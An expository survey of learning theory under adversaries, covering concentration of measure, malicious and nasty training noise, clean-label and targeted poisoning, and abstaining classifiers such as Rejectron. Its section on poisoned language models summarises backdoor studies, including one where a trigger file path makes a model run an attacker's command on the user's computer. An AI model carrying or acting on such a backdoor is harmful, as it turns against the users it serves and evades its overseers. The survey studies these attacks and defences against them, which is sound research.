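In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested image collections directly by looking for a region that contains a given share of the images but is hard to reach from the rest. If there is one, a predictor could make all its errors there and still be fairly robust, so concentration can't force a higher robust risk. They covered dense clusters of images with high-dimensional boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then measured the size of that region on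 images they had not used in the search.

Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead, favouring directions in which the images vary most. On artificial Gaussian data, their method gave 84.18 per cent, against a correct value of 84.13 per cent, while the earlier method found no useful region. The table compares both methods with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. The limits in the table apply to the change in each pixel.

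| Images and limit | Where the errors are | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Outside the boxes | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | In a half-space | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Outside the boxes | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | In a half-space | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |

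The half-space shows that the MNIST network is much further from the limit set by concentration than it seemed in 2019. For CIFAR-10, concentration accounts for at most about one percentage point of the error that an attack adds to an error rate of 5 per cent. Attacks add about 18 points even for the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison. Prescott and colleagues therefore ruled out concentration as the main cause of the vulnerability of current image classifiers, at least on these benchmarks.

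Images, unlike the inputs in the Gaussian example, vary much more in some directions than in others. If the standard deviation in one direction were 10 instead of 1, a half-space in that direction containing 1 per cent of the inputs would start 23.3 from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues had already found such a half-space for MNIST, containing 1 per cent of the digits. The average Euclidean distance to it is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3.

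A more robust arrangement of errors exists, but a learning algorithm may not be able to produce it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) points out that the best half-space for the errors may lie where learners rarely err. For two Gaussian clouds with different labels, it lies on the far side of one cloud, where the inputs are easiest to classify. A predictor that erred only there would be very robust, but real learners err mostly near the boundary between the classes.

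Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to regions where people disagree about the labels. An image's *label uncertainty* is 1 minus the share of people who choose its official label, plus the share who choose the most popular alternative. If the official label is "cat", and 70 per cent of people choose it while 20 per cent choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.5. When the errors had to fall on images about as uncertain as those that current networks get wrong, the best possible robustness on CIFAR-10 was much lower and closer to what trained networks achieve. They concluded that uncertain images may explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does. But this limit applies only to predictors whose errors resemble those of current networks, so a learner with different errors could exceed it.

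### Finding the nearby error

An attacker who knows from a theorem that an error is nearby still has to find it. In the Gaussian example, suppose the errors fill a half-space whose direction the attacker doesn't know. A perturbation of length 4.65 in the right direction causes an error on 99 per cent of inputs. In a random direction, it moves the input only about 0.08 towards or away from the half-space, and the error rate rises on average from 1 per cent to about 1.02 per cent. Shafahi and colleagues listed the difficulty of this search as one reason a classifier might be safe in practice even though adversarial examples exist.

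The difficulty of finding errors gives a classifier little protection when its inputs are made up of many independent parts. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an attacker can then find a nearby error in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of parts, as long as the error rate isn't negligibly small. An attacker who can compute the slope of the loss often needs far fewer steps. On the spheres, 20 million random points included no errors, but such an attacker, starting from a random point, usually found one within 1,000 steps. Finding the *nearest* error is computationally hard in general, so the nearest errors may be even closer than the ones the attack finds.

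Against a fixed predictor, an attacker who can choose any input has an easier search, because it only needs to find one input that the predictor gets wrong. An attacker limited to small perturbations has to search again for each new clean input, even when the theorem guarantees that an adversarial example exists.

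## Adversaries who corrupt the training data

Another classical adversary in learning theory corrupts the training data and leaves the test inputs clean and random. Like the adversary of the online game, it can choose any input, but it controls only a small share of the training examples.

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) analysed this adversary and credits it to Valiant (1985). Later papers call the model *malicious noise*. Each training example is, with probability 1 − η, a random input from the distribution D with its true label. Otherwise, the adversary chooses any input and any label. It knows the true function, D and the learner's internal state. The learner isn't told which examples came from the adversary, and its score is its ordinary error on clean inputs.

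### How much corruption a learner can survive

No learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), because the adversary can then make two different functions produce the same data. Two thresholds, at 0.4 and 0.6, illustrate Kearns and Li's argument. Suppose 95 per cent of clean inputs are 0.9, which both thresholds label 1, and the other 5 per cent are 0.5, on which they disagree. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it shows the learner 0.5 with the wrong label.

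If the learner receives 1,050 examples and η is 1/21, the adversary supplies about 50 of them. Of the other 1,000, about 50 show 0.5 with its true label. The learner therefore sees 0.5 equally often with each label, whichever threshold is true, and a larger sample has the same proportions. Any fixed answer at 0.5 is wrong for one of the two thresholds, and the error is then 5 per cent.

In general, the false examples balance the true ones when η = (1 − η)ε, which gives

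η = ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.05, the limit is about 4.8 per cent. It also holds for higher values of η, because the adversary can leave some of the examples it controls uncorrupted.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) gives the adversary more power. Under *nasty noise*, it sees the whole clean sample before it picks which examples to replace, up to a share of about η. This roughly doubles the error it can force. Suppose 10 per cent of clean inputs are 0.5. In a sample of 1,000, about 100 examples have input 0.5, and the adversary reverses the labels of 50 of them, which is 5 per cent of the sample. The learner again can't tell which threshold is true, and a wrong guess now gives an error of 10 per cent. A malicious adversary can't do this, because the examples it replaces are chosen at random, and most of them have input 0.9.

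In these examples, a learner can halve its expected error by flipping a coin at 0.5. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out how much randomness helps in general. The table gives the lowest error a learner can approach for every class of finite VC dimension.

| Adversary | Fixed predictor | Randomised predictor | Both at η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | Half of that | 5.3% and 2.6% |
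| Nasty | 2η | 3η/2 | 10% and 7.5% |
| Nasty, if the learner knows D | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

For a fixed predictor, it is enough to choose the function in H that disagrees with the fewest examples. For malicious noise, Blanc's randomised learner picks at random among majority votes of up to seven functions in H. Picking at random among single functions in H can't reach the optimum, so the best predictor may lie outside H, as in robust learning.

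Learning takes many examples when η is close to the limit ε/(1 + ε). Let Δ be the distance between them. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, for classes of large enough VC dimension v, choosing the function with the fewest disagreements can need on the order of vε/Δ² examples when Δ is small. For ε = 0.05 and η = 4.5 per cent, that is about 7,300v examples, ignoring constant factors.

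The nasty adversary has more options than the malicious one, but with unlimited computing time the same classes are learnable against both. In either case, a learner can reach an error proportional to η exactly when the VC dimension is finite. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same classes are also learnable against both by algorithms that run in a reasonable time, if the algorithm must work for every distribution. If it has to work for only one known distribution, the nasty adversary can be stronger by any factor. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a fast algorithm can learn some classes with malicious noise at rate η, but no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing on those classes with nasty noise at rate η/1000.

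This gap comes from contradictions in the data. A malicious adversary who falsifies a particular example usually has to leave the true copy in the sample. The same input then appears with both labels, so one label must be false. A nasty adversary can replace the true copy. For learners that ignore contradictory pairs, Blanc and colleagues showed that the noise rates tolerable under the two adversaries differ by at most about a factor of two.

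### A defence against one adversary can fail against the other

The malicious adversary can change training examples but not test inputs, and the perturbation adversary can do the reverse, so a guarantee against one doesn't imply a guarantee against the other.

Suppose half of all people have height 0.45, the other half have height 0.55, and the true cutoff for being tall is 0.5. An attacker at test time may alter a recorded height by up to 0.03, which can't move anyone across the cutoff, so the data are robustly realizable.

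A malicious adversary now supplies 1 per cent of the training examples, all showing 0.54 with the label "not tall". The threshold with the fewest disagreements has its cut above 0.54 but no higher than 0.55. It classifies every clean input correctly, so the learner has withstood the malicious noise. But a test-time attacker can record every tall person as 0.52, which is below the cut, so the robust risk is 50 per cent.

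The halfway rule has the opposite weakness. On clean data from this population, it puts its cut at 0.5 once the data include both labels, and its robust risk is zero. But a single false example, a height of 1 labelled "not tall", raises its ordinary error to 50 per cent, even if the other million examples are correct. The largest example labelled 0 is now 1 and the smallest labelled 1 is 0.55, so the rule moves its cut to 0.775 and labels everyone "not tall".

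A learner can guard against both adversaries here by picking the threshold that fails on the fewest training examples when each may move by 0.03. Thresholds between 0.48 and 0.52 fail only on false examples, while any other threshold fails on about half of the true ones. The Kearns and Li limit still applies to this learner, because robust risk is never lower than ordinary error.

### Correct labels aimed at one test input

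The Kearns and Li argument relies on false labels. An attacker who may add only correctly labelled examples can't much increase the average error of a learner that fits all its data, since the original random examples are still in the sample, but can still make the learner misclassify a particular input. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, studied an attacker who knows the training set and one test input, and adds any number of correctly labelled examples to make the learner misclassify that input. The *attackable rate* is the probability that the attack succeeds on a random test input.

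Two learners that both fit the data can have very different attackable rates. Suppose H contains all intervals between 0 and 1, and the true function labels everything 0. One learner predicts the longest interval of 1s that fits the examples. The attacker can fill all the other gaps with examples labelled 0 until the gap around the test input is the longest, so this learner's attackable rate is 100 per cent. Another learner predicts the shortest interval that fits, so in this case it always answers 0. For any true interval, this second learner's attackable rate equals its ordinary error, because adding correct examples can only correct its mistakes.

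When the concepts being learned are thresholds, every learner that fits its data is safe from an adversary who can only add correctly labelled examples. Such a learner can misclassify only inputs between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, and more correct examples can shrink this gap but never widen it.

No learner is safe when the true boundary is flat and the inputs have two or more dimensions. In three dimensions, suppose the inputs lie on a sphere. The true boundary is a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle, and every clean input lies on that circle and has label 1. To attack an input x, the attacker draws a circle of the same size that touches the true one only at x, and adds examples from it, which have label 0. If the true function was picked at random, the learner can't tell which circle is the real one, and the label of x depends on which it is. Any learner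 is therefore wrong about x half the time.

A margin makes flat boundaries learnable again, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions n. One planted example can be enough to fool a support vector machine, the standard method for picking the boundary with the largest margin. The attacker labels the example 0 and places it closer to the test input than any training example labelled 1. Blum and colleagues gave a distribution with a margin of 1/8 on which this method needs at least e^(n/128)/(768ε) examples to reduce its expected attackable rate to ε. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, that is about 690 million examples.

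If the attacker can add at most t examples, the learner can limit the damage by splitting its data into 10t + 1 blocks, fitting a function to each, and taking a majority vote. For t = 1 there are 11 blocks, and the vote is wrong only if at least six functions err. The planted example can affect only one function, so at least five functions fitted to clean data must err on the same input. This is rare if each has a small error. The method needs on the order of vt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no method can succeed with fewer.

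An attacker who knows the test input and can replace a share η of the training set with anything can do more harm than malicious or nasty noise. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, 2022) reports that the lowest error a learner can guarantee against this attacker in the realizable case is of order vη, where v is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class H. The limits for malicious and nasty noise don't grow with v. In the agnostic case, the attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner to at least twice that of the best hypothesis in H. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that randomised learners can do better, with an excess error of order √(vη).

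Concentration of measure applies to training sets too. Mahloujifar and colleagues treated the training set as one input made up of m independent parts. Suppose 5 per cent of random training sets of 10,000 examples lead a learner to misclassify a certain test input. By the bound for inputs with many parts, replacing 276 well-chosen examples is enough to cause that mistake for 99 per cent of training sets. This number grows in proportion to √m, so for a training set of a million examples it is about 0.3 per cent of them.

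### Attacks on both stages

A *hybrid* attack corrupts the training data and then perturbs the test inputs. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* that, under the exact-in-the-ball convention, such an attack can make a class unlearnable even if the poisoning is extremely light and adds no false labels.

Suppose two flat boundaries disagree on 0.1 per cent of the earlier Gaussian inputs, which have 3,072 numbers each. The poisoner removes every training example on which they disagree, about one in a thousand. The learner then can't tell which boundary is correct, so for at least one of them its predictor errs on at least 0.05 per cent of inputs. In that case, by the isoperimetric inequality, at least 99 per cent of inputs lie within a distance of 5.62 of an error, and this distance is about a tenth of an input's typical length.

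Perturbations alone make this problem very hard. To keep the robust risk below 1 per cent against changes of that length, the learner would need an error rate below about 10⁻¹⁵. Diochnos and colleagues showed that if the attacker can change inputs by a small share ρ of their length, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with ρ²n. With finite precision, though, some enormous sample would be enough. No sample is large enough under the hybrid attack, because the poisoner removes the informative examples however many there are. The poisoned share can be as small as 1/n¹⁰ if the permitted perturbation is long enough. Whether similar results hold under the constant-in-the-ball convention was left open.

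### Poisoned language models

Language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to create a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. Their documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

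This result is compatible with the limits for malicious and nasty noise, which concern average error on clean inputs. The trigger almost never occurs in clean inputs, so a model can have a very low average error and still fail whenever the trigger appears. The number of planted documents mattered much more than their share, so Blum and colleagues' attacker, who has a fixed number of examples, is a closer match to this attack than one who controls a fixed share. But Blum and colleagues' voting defence would require training many separate models.

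Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, and further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the trigger made a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 0.1 per cent of the initial training text poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later, clean stages of training. Given 32 attempts at each test request containing the trigger, a model with 4 billion weights issued the command at least once for 92.7 per cent of the requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for a model with 600 million weights. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which can occur in a user's own request, so an attacker who has poisoned the training text may not need access to the test input.

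### Why online learning has no separate training stage

In the online game, each test input later becomes a training example, so an adversary can use the same input to cause a mistake now and to prepare a later one. For example, if every true label is 0, the learner that predicts the longest interval errs when the adversary shows a new number inside that interval. The learner then predicts the longest remaining gap, and the adversary shows a number inside that. The learner errs in every round because of the same weakness that gave it an attackable rate of 100 per cent.

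A single mistake bound covers both stages, because the sequence stays realizable whether the adversary plants correctly labelled examples or withholds informative ones. If the learner runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm, receives the true label after each attack and can update, a hybrid attack under the exact convention can therefore succeed at most lit(H) times.

False labels remove this protection, because a single one can make the Standard Optimal Algorithm permanently discard the true function. If the adversary may falsify a fixed share of the labels, the number of false labels grows with the length of the game, and the learner can aim only for low regret.

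## Arbitrary inputs when the classifier may abstain

A fixed classifier that must always answer has no guarantee against arbitrary inputs because, as Głuch and Urbanke pointed out, an attacker can find one error and repeat it. Errors can also accumulate without an adversary. For example, a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19, which appeared in many scans a year later.

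*Selective classification* allows the classifier to abstain. The learner outputs a predictor h and a set S of inputs, uses h to classify inputs in S, and rejects all others. Rejecting every input would avoid all errors, so a useful guarantee must also limit rejections.

For thresholds, the learner need only reject every number between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. All thresholds that fit the examples agree outside this gap, so the learner never gives a wrong answer, whatever the adversary submits. By the earlier argument about strips, 148 random examples are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the learner rejects at most 5 per cent of clean inputs.

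The same rule fails for intervals. If all the training examples have label 0, the true interval could lie between any two neighbouring examples, so the intervals that fit the data disagree about every input outside the sample. A learner that answered only where they all agree would reject almost every input.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem by letting the learner see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. In the interval example, the learner rejects every test input in a gap between neighbouring training examples if that gap contains more than k test inputs, and answers 0 everywhere else. The true interval lies inside a single gap, so the learner gives at most k wrong answers. An adversary who wants to repeat one error has to put many inputs in the same gap, and the learner can detect this without the labels.

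### The order of moves

The full game has five steps.

1. The learner receives n clean examples with their labels and picks a predictor h from H.
2. Chance draws a clean test set of n inputs from the same distribution.
3. The adversary replaces as many of these test inputs as it likes with any inputs at all. It knows the true function, the training examples, the clean test set, h and the learner's algorithm.
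4. The learner sees the resulting test inputs, without labels, and chooses S.
5. The learner answers h(x) for every test input x in S and rejects the rest.

The adversary moves before the learner chooses S, but if the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out which S any test set would lead to. The true function still supplies all the labels, as in the clean-label attacks on training data.

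The learner is scored on the share of the final test inputs that it answers wrongly and the share of the *original* clean test inputs that lie outside S. It can't be expected to limit rejections in the final test set, because the adversary may have filled that set with inputs that nobody could classify from the training data. But if the adversary replaces 30 per cent of the inputs and the learner would reject 5 per cent of the clean ones, the learner rejects at most 35 per cent of the final set.

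A simpler version, called *PQ learning*, replaces the adversary's test set with random draws from a second distribution Q. The training examples come from P, and both distributions may be anything. The learner succeeds if

(probability that an input from P lies outside S) + (probability that an input from Q lies in S and h gets it wrong) ≤ ε,

and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Q can't depend on h, which makes this adversary weaker than the one in the five-step game.

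### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, *Rejectron*, handles both versions. It looks for functions in H that fit the training data as well as h does but label many test inputs differently.

1. Choose an h in H that fits all the training examples, and let S contain every input.
2. Among the functions in H that agree with h on every training example, find the function c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs in S.
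3. If c disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the test inputs, stop and return h and S.
4. Otherwise, remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

Each search needs only one ordinary fit to artificial data. The data contain n + 1 copies of every training example, labeled by h, and one copy of every test input still in S, with the opposite of h's label. Disagreeing with h on even one training example therefore adds more errors than disagreeing on all the test inputs could remove.

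When Rejectron stops, it is wrong about at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. The true function f agrees with h on the training examples, so f is always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the test inputs in S, f would disagree with h on every input h got wrong, and the algorithm would have continued.

Rejectron also rejects few clean inputs. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a short list of functions from H determines S. This S contains every training example. The clean test inputs come from the same distribution, so by an argument from VC theory S is unlikely to leave out many of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share it leaves out is at most

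(1/n)·((2d/ε)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)),

where d is the VC dimension of H.

A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rejections. Setting ε to about √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) makes the two bounds roughly equal. With 10,000 examples and the class of intervals, which has VC dimension 2, both bounds are then about 7.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Every class of finite VC dimension is therefore learnable even with arbitrary test inputs, if the learner may abstain and sees the test inputs together. This still holds if the adversary adds correctly labelled examples to the training sample, as long as it removes none of the original n.

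### The cost in examples

An error of order √(d/n) is much worse than the d/n of ordinary learning. The interval example shows why reducing wrong answers conflicts with reducing rejections. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, all labelled 0, and 1,000 test inputs. With a cutoff of k = 20, the learner gives wrong answers to at most 2 per cent of the test inputs. But the adversary can crowd as many as 47 gaps past the cutoff, and the learner then also rejects the clean inputs in them. If the adversary picks the gaps with the most clean inputs, the learner rejects about 25 per cent of the clean inputs. With a cutoff of 100, the adversary can crowd only nine gaps and the learner rejects about 7 per cent of the clean inputs, but it may give wrong answers to 10 per cent of the test inputs.

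Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid both rejections and errors in general. For every d there is a class of VC dimension d, with distributions P and Q, for which the expected rejections on P plus errors on Q are at least a constant times √(d/n). More unlabelled test inputs don't help, because the bound holds even if the learner knows P and Q.

A small example shows where the square root comes from, though it isn't their proof. Suppose there are 100 rare inputs. One of them, picked at random, has label 1, and every other input, rare or not, has label 0. Each rare input has probability 1/10,000 in clean data, but the test inputs are spread evenly over the 100. After 10,000 training examples, about 37 of the rare inputs are still unseen, and the one with label 1 may be among them. Rejecting all 37 means rejecting 0.37 per cent of clean inputs. Answering 0 for all 37 risks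 an error on 1 per cent of test inputs, compared with 0.01 per cent if the test inputs were clean.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if no function in H is exactly right. If the best function errs on a share η of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is 5 per cent when η is 2 per cent.

### An experiment with handwritten letters

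Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on eight lower-case letters from EMNIST, a standard collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 7,000 images of each letter. For the attack, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel in each copy by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. They mixed these 24,000 images with 24,000 ordinary ones to make a test set. A second test set contained capital letters instead of the altered copies.

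The simplified method trains another classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejects whatever looks too much like a test image. With a suitable cutoff, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on either test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides what to reject without seeing the test set, did very well on the capitals. It rejected 45.89 per cent of that set and had an error rate of 0.81 per cent. Under attack its error rate was 76.78 per cent, even though it rejected 24.04 per cent of the images. (The 76.78 per cent presumably leaves out the ordinary letters, which made up half the test set and which SelectiveNet almost always got right.)

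This attack is easy to notice because thousands of nearly identical images stand out. The attacker also did not try to imitate the training images or avoid the second classifier. Rejectron's guarantee covers an attacker who does both, but the simplified method has no such guarantee.

### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron relies on finding the best-fitting function in H, which is computationally hard even for some simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for faster algorithms by requiring less of the learner. Their TDS learner either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions with high probability.

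- *Soundness*: if it accepts, its classifier errs on at most a share ε of inputs from the test distribution.
- *Completeness*: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

For thresholds, the learner can count how many test inputs fall between its largest training example labelled 0 and its smallest labelled 1, and accept the whole test set if there are few enough. If an adversary puts 10 per cent of the test inputs in that gap, this learner discards the whole set, whereas a PQ learner can reject only those 10 per cent and answer the rest.

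Klivans and colleagues found fast algorithms for several classes when the training distribution is a convenient one, such as a Gaussian. One method compares averages of products of a few coordinates in the training and test samples, and rejects if they differ too much. Otherwise, a polynomial that fits the training data also does well on the test data. The method works for any class whose functions lie between suitable pairs of low-degree polynomials, and it assumes nothing about the test distribution.

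A PQ learner can do a TDS learner's job by rejecting the whole test set whenever its selector rejects more than a small share of it. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that, conversely, any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, if both have to work for every training distribution. This is surprising because a TDS learner doesn't indicate which inputs are at fault.

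Suppose the TDS learner rejects a sample of m test inputs. It would have accepted m inputs from the training distribution, so we can replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time and watch its probability of rejecting rise from near 0 to near 1. At least one replacement must raise it by about 1/m. This gives a very weak test for whether a single input came from the training or the test distribution. By combining many such tests, the reduction divides the input space into regions of three kinds:

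- regions where the TDS learner accepts, so its classifier can answer;
- regions that contain almost only test inputs, which the PQ learner rejects;
- regions that contain almost only training inputs, where any answer will do because test inputs rarely fall there.

Earlier work showed that PQ learning is at least as hard, in computing time, as some problems that have been open for decades. The equivalence extends this result to TDS learning for flat boundaries, even with a margin. The fast algorithms of 2023 therefore needed their assumptions about the training distribution. The 2026 paper shows that flat boundaries can be learned without such assumptions if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. A fast PQ learner then exists for every pair of distributions.

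### Streams with injected inputs

A mail filter has to handle each message as it arrives, without seeing later ones. Goel and colleagues studied abstention in this streaming setting, where each round goes as follows.

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input.
2. If it does, it may choose any input. If not, the input is a fresh random draw from a fixed clean distribution D.
3. The learner answers 0 or 1, or abstains.
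4. The learner sees the true label, but not whether the adversary injected the input.

Wrong answers always count against the learner, abstentions count only on clean inputs, and the adversary may inject as often as it likes.

In some applications, abstaining on injected inputs does no harm, so the learner need not be penalized for it. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. If it waits instead, it is no slower than a processor that never guesses. Its owner wants the extra speed on ordinary programs and doesn't mind if an attacker's program runs at normal speed.

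Thresholds show how much abstention helps. Suppose the learner knows D, the distribution of clean inputs. An input that falls in the gap between the known 0s and the known 1s splits the gap in two, and its true label determines which part remains. The learner predicts the label that would leave the more probable part, so each mistake at least halves the gap's probability. Once that probability is below 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, the learner abstains on everything in the gap. For T = 10,000, it makes at most 14 mistakes and expects to abstain on fewer than one clean input over all the rounds. Without abstention, the arbitrary adversary could force 10,000 mistakes.

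For a general class of VC dimension d and a known distribution D, Goel and colleagues' learner makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and an expected d abstentions on clean inputs, up to constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the mistakes to order d log T and the abstentions to two, using a single measure of the remaining uncertainty.

Let V be the set of functions in H that still count as possible, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. The measure is

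Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

where ρ₀(V) is 1 and β is a number the learner chooses. When an input x arrives, the learner computes Θ for the functions in V that label x as 0 and for those that label it as 1. If both values exceed three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value. After a mistake, it removes the functions that gave the wrong label.

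The mistake bound follows from how far Θ can fall. A mistake leaves the smaller value, which is at most three quarters of Θ(V). At the start Θ is at most (1 + β)^d, and it never falls below 1 because the true function always remains. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

Over T rounds, the learner abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs in expectation. If a set of inputs can be labelled in every way both by the functions that label x as 0 and by those that label x as 1, then the set with x added can also be labelled in every way. The two values therefore add up to at most Θ(V) plus a term E(x) that measures how many such sets x extends. If the learner abstains on x, the sum is more than 1.5·Θ(V), so E(x) is more than half of Θ(V). But the average of E(x) over clean inputs is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, the learner therefore abstains on a clean input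 with probability at most 2/β, and summing over the T rounds gives the bound.

With d = 10, T = 10,000 and β = T, the learner makes at most 320 mistakes, and its expected number of clean abstentions is at most two. Lowering β to 100 reduces the bound on mistakes to 160 but raises the bound on expected clean abstentions to 200. The learner uses labels only after mistakes, so it doesn't need the label of an input on which it abstained.

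### When the clean distribution is unknown

A real mail filter doesn't know the distribution of clean messages, and it can't simply estimate that distribution from the stream, because it doesn't know which messages were injected. How much worse does the filter perform without this knowledge?

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that this makes learning much harder even when the VC dimension is 1. For T = 10,000, the proof uses a tree in which every branching point has 100 children. The true function assigns label 1 to the points on one hidden path and 0 to all others. The stream has 100 blocks of 100 rounds. Each block shows random children of the next point on the path, and only one of the 100 possible children has label 1.

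One of the 100 blocks, picked at random, is clean. The adversary injects all the others, and they look the same to the learner, so an abstention has a 1 in 100 chance of counting. Until the child with label 1 has appeared, an answer also has about a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. Because both choices carry this risk, the expected total of mistakes and clean abstentions over all T rounds is of order √T, whatever the learner does. A learner that knew D could recognise the clean block and abstain in all the others without adding to the total.

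Goel and colleagues had already brought the number of errors within a logarithmic factor of √T for classes of VC dimension 1, but nobody knew whether every class of finite VC dimension was learnable when D is unknown. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that every such class is learnable if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes its injections in advance. The method combines many candidate learners, at least one of which uses only clean examples, and its errors grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then reduced this to √(dT), which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

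They replaced the probabilities in Θ with a count of the sets in the observed history that the remaining functions can still label in every possible way. Ordinary frequencies would not work, because an adversary can lower them by injecting many copies of an input the learner already knows. The count works because the clean inputs are equally likely to have arrived in any order, and only a limited number of inputs in the history would each make the learner abstain if it came last. The latest clean input is therefore rarely one of them.

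The table compares these results. It leaves out constants, except for the two abstentions, and also leaves out logarithmic factors when D is unknown.

| Clean distribution | Classes | Adversary | Mistakes | Clean abstentions | Result by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Finite VC dimension | Adaptive | d² log T | d | Goel and colleagues |
| Known | Finite VC dimension | Adaptive | d log T | 2 | Blanchard and colleagues |
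| Unknown | VC dimension 1 | Adaptive | √T | √T | Goel and colleagues |
| Unknown | Flat boundaries in the plane | Adaptive | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| Unknown | Finite VC dimension | Oblivious | T^(3/4) | d²·T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
| Unknown | Finite VC dimension | Oblivious | √(dT) | √(dT) | Blanchard and colleagues |

A learner can also trade one kind of error for the other. For any α from 0 up to 1, Blanchard and colleagues' method makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) clean abstentions against an oblivious adversary, and no learner can do better on both for every class. So a learner that doesn't know D can't keep both numbers low, although one that knows D can. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, √(dT) is 316, close to the bound of 320 mistakes when D is known. With a million rounds, √(dT) rises to 3,162, but the bound for a known D rises only to 480.

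Clean-label poisoning can defeat every learner of straight-line boundaries in the plane. Edelman and Goel explain that this attack uses many planted examples to cause one error. But in a stream, the learner can abstain on the planted examples without penalty, so the attack causes only that one error.

Adaptive adversaries are harder to handle because their later injections can depend on earlier clean inputs. The order of the clean inputs therefore affects the rest of the stream, and the argument about reordering fails. Blanchard and colleagues obtain a similar tradeoff against adaptive adversaries for some classes, including flat boundaries in p dimensions. But their bound contains the factor p⁵·log⁵T, so it is useless for short streams. Yu and Blanchard asked whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adaptive adversary when D is unknown, and the question is still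 open.

### A learner may reject every perturbed input

All these guarantees hold for any test input, including every small perturbation of a clean one. But they don't imply robust accuracy, because the learner may reject the perturbed inputs.

Suppose half of the clean heights are 0.2, with label 0, and half are 0.8, with label 1. An attacker raises every 0.2 in the test set to 0.21 and lowers every 0.8 to 0.79. A threshold at 0.5 still classifies every input correctly. If Rejectron starts with this threshold as h, it finds another threshold, at 0.205, that fits the training data but classifies 0.21 differently from h. Its next search finds one at 0.795 that also fits the training data but classifies 0.79 differently from h. Rejectron therefore rejects the entire test set for any ε well below a half.

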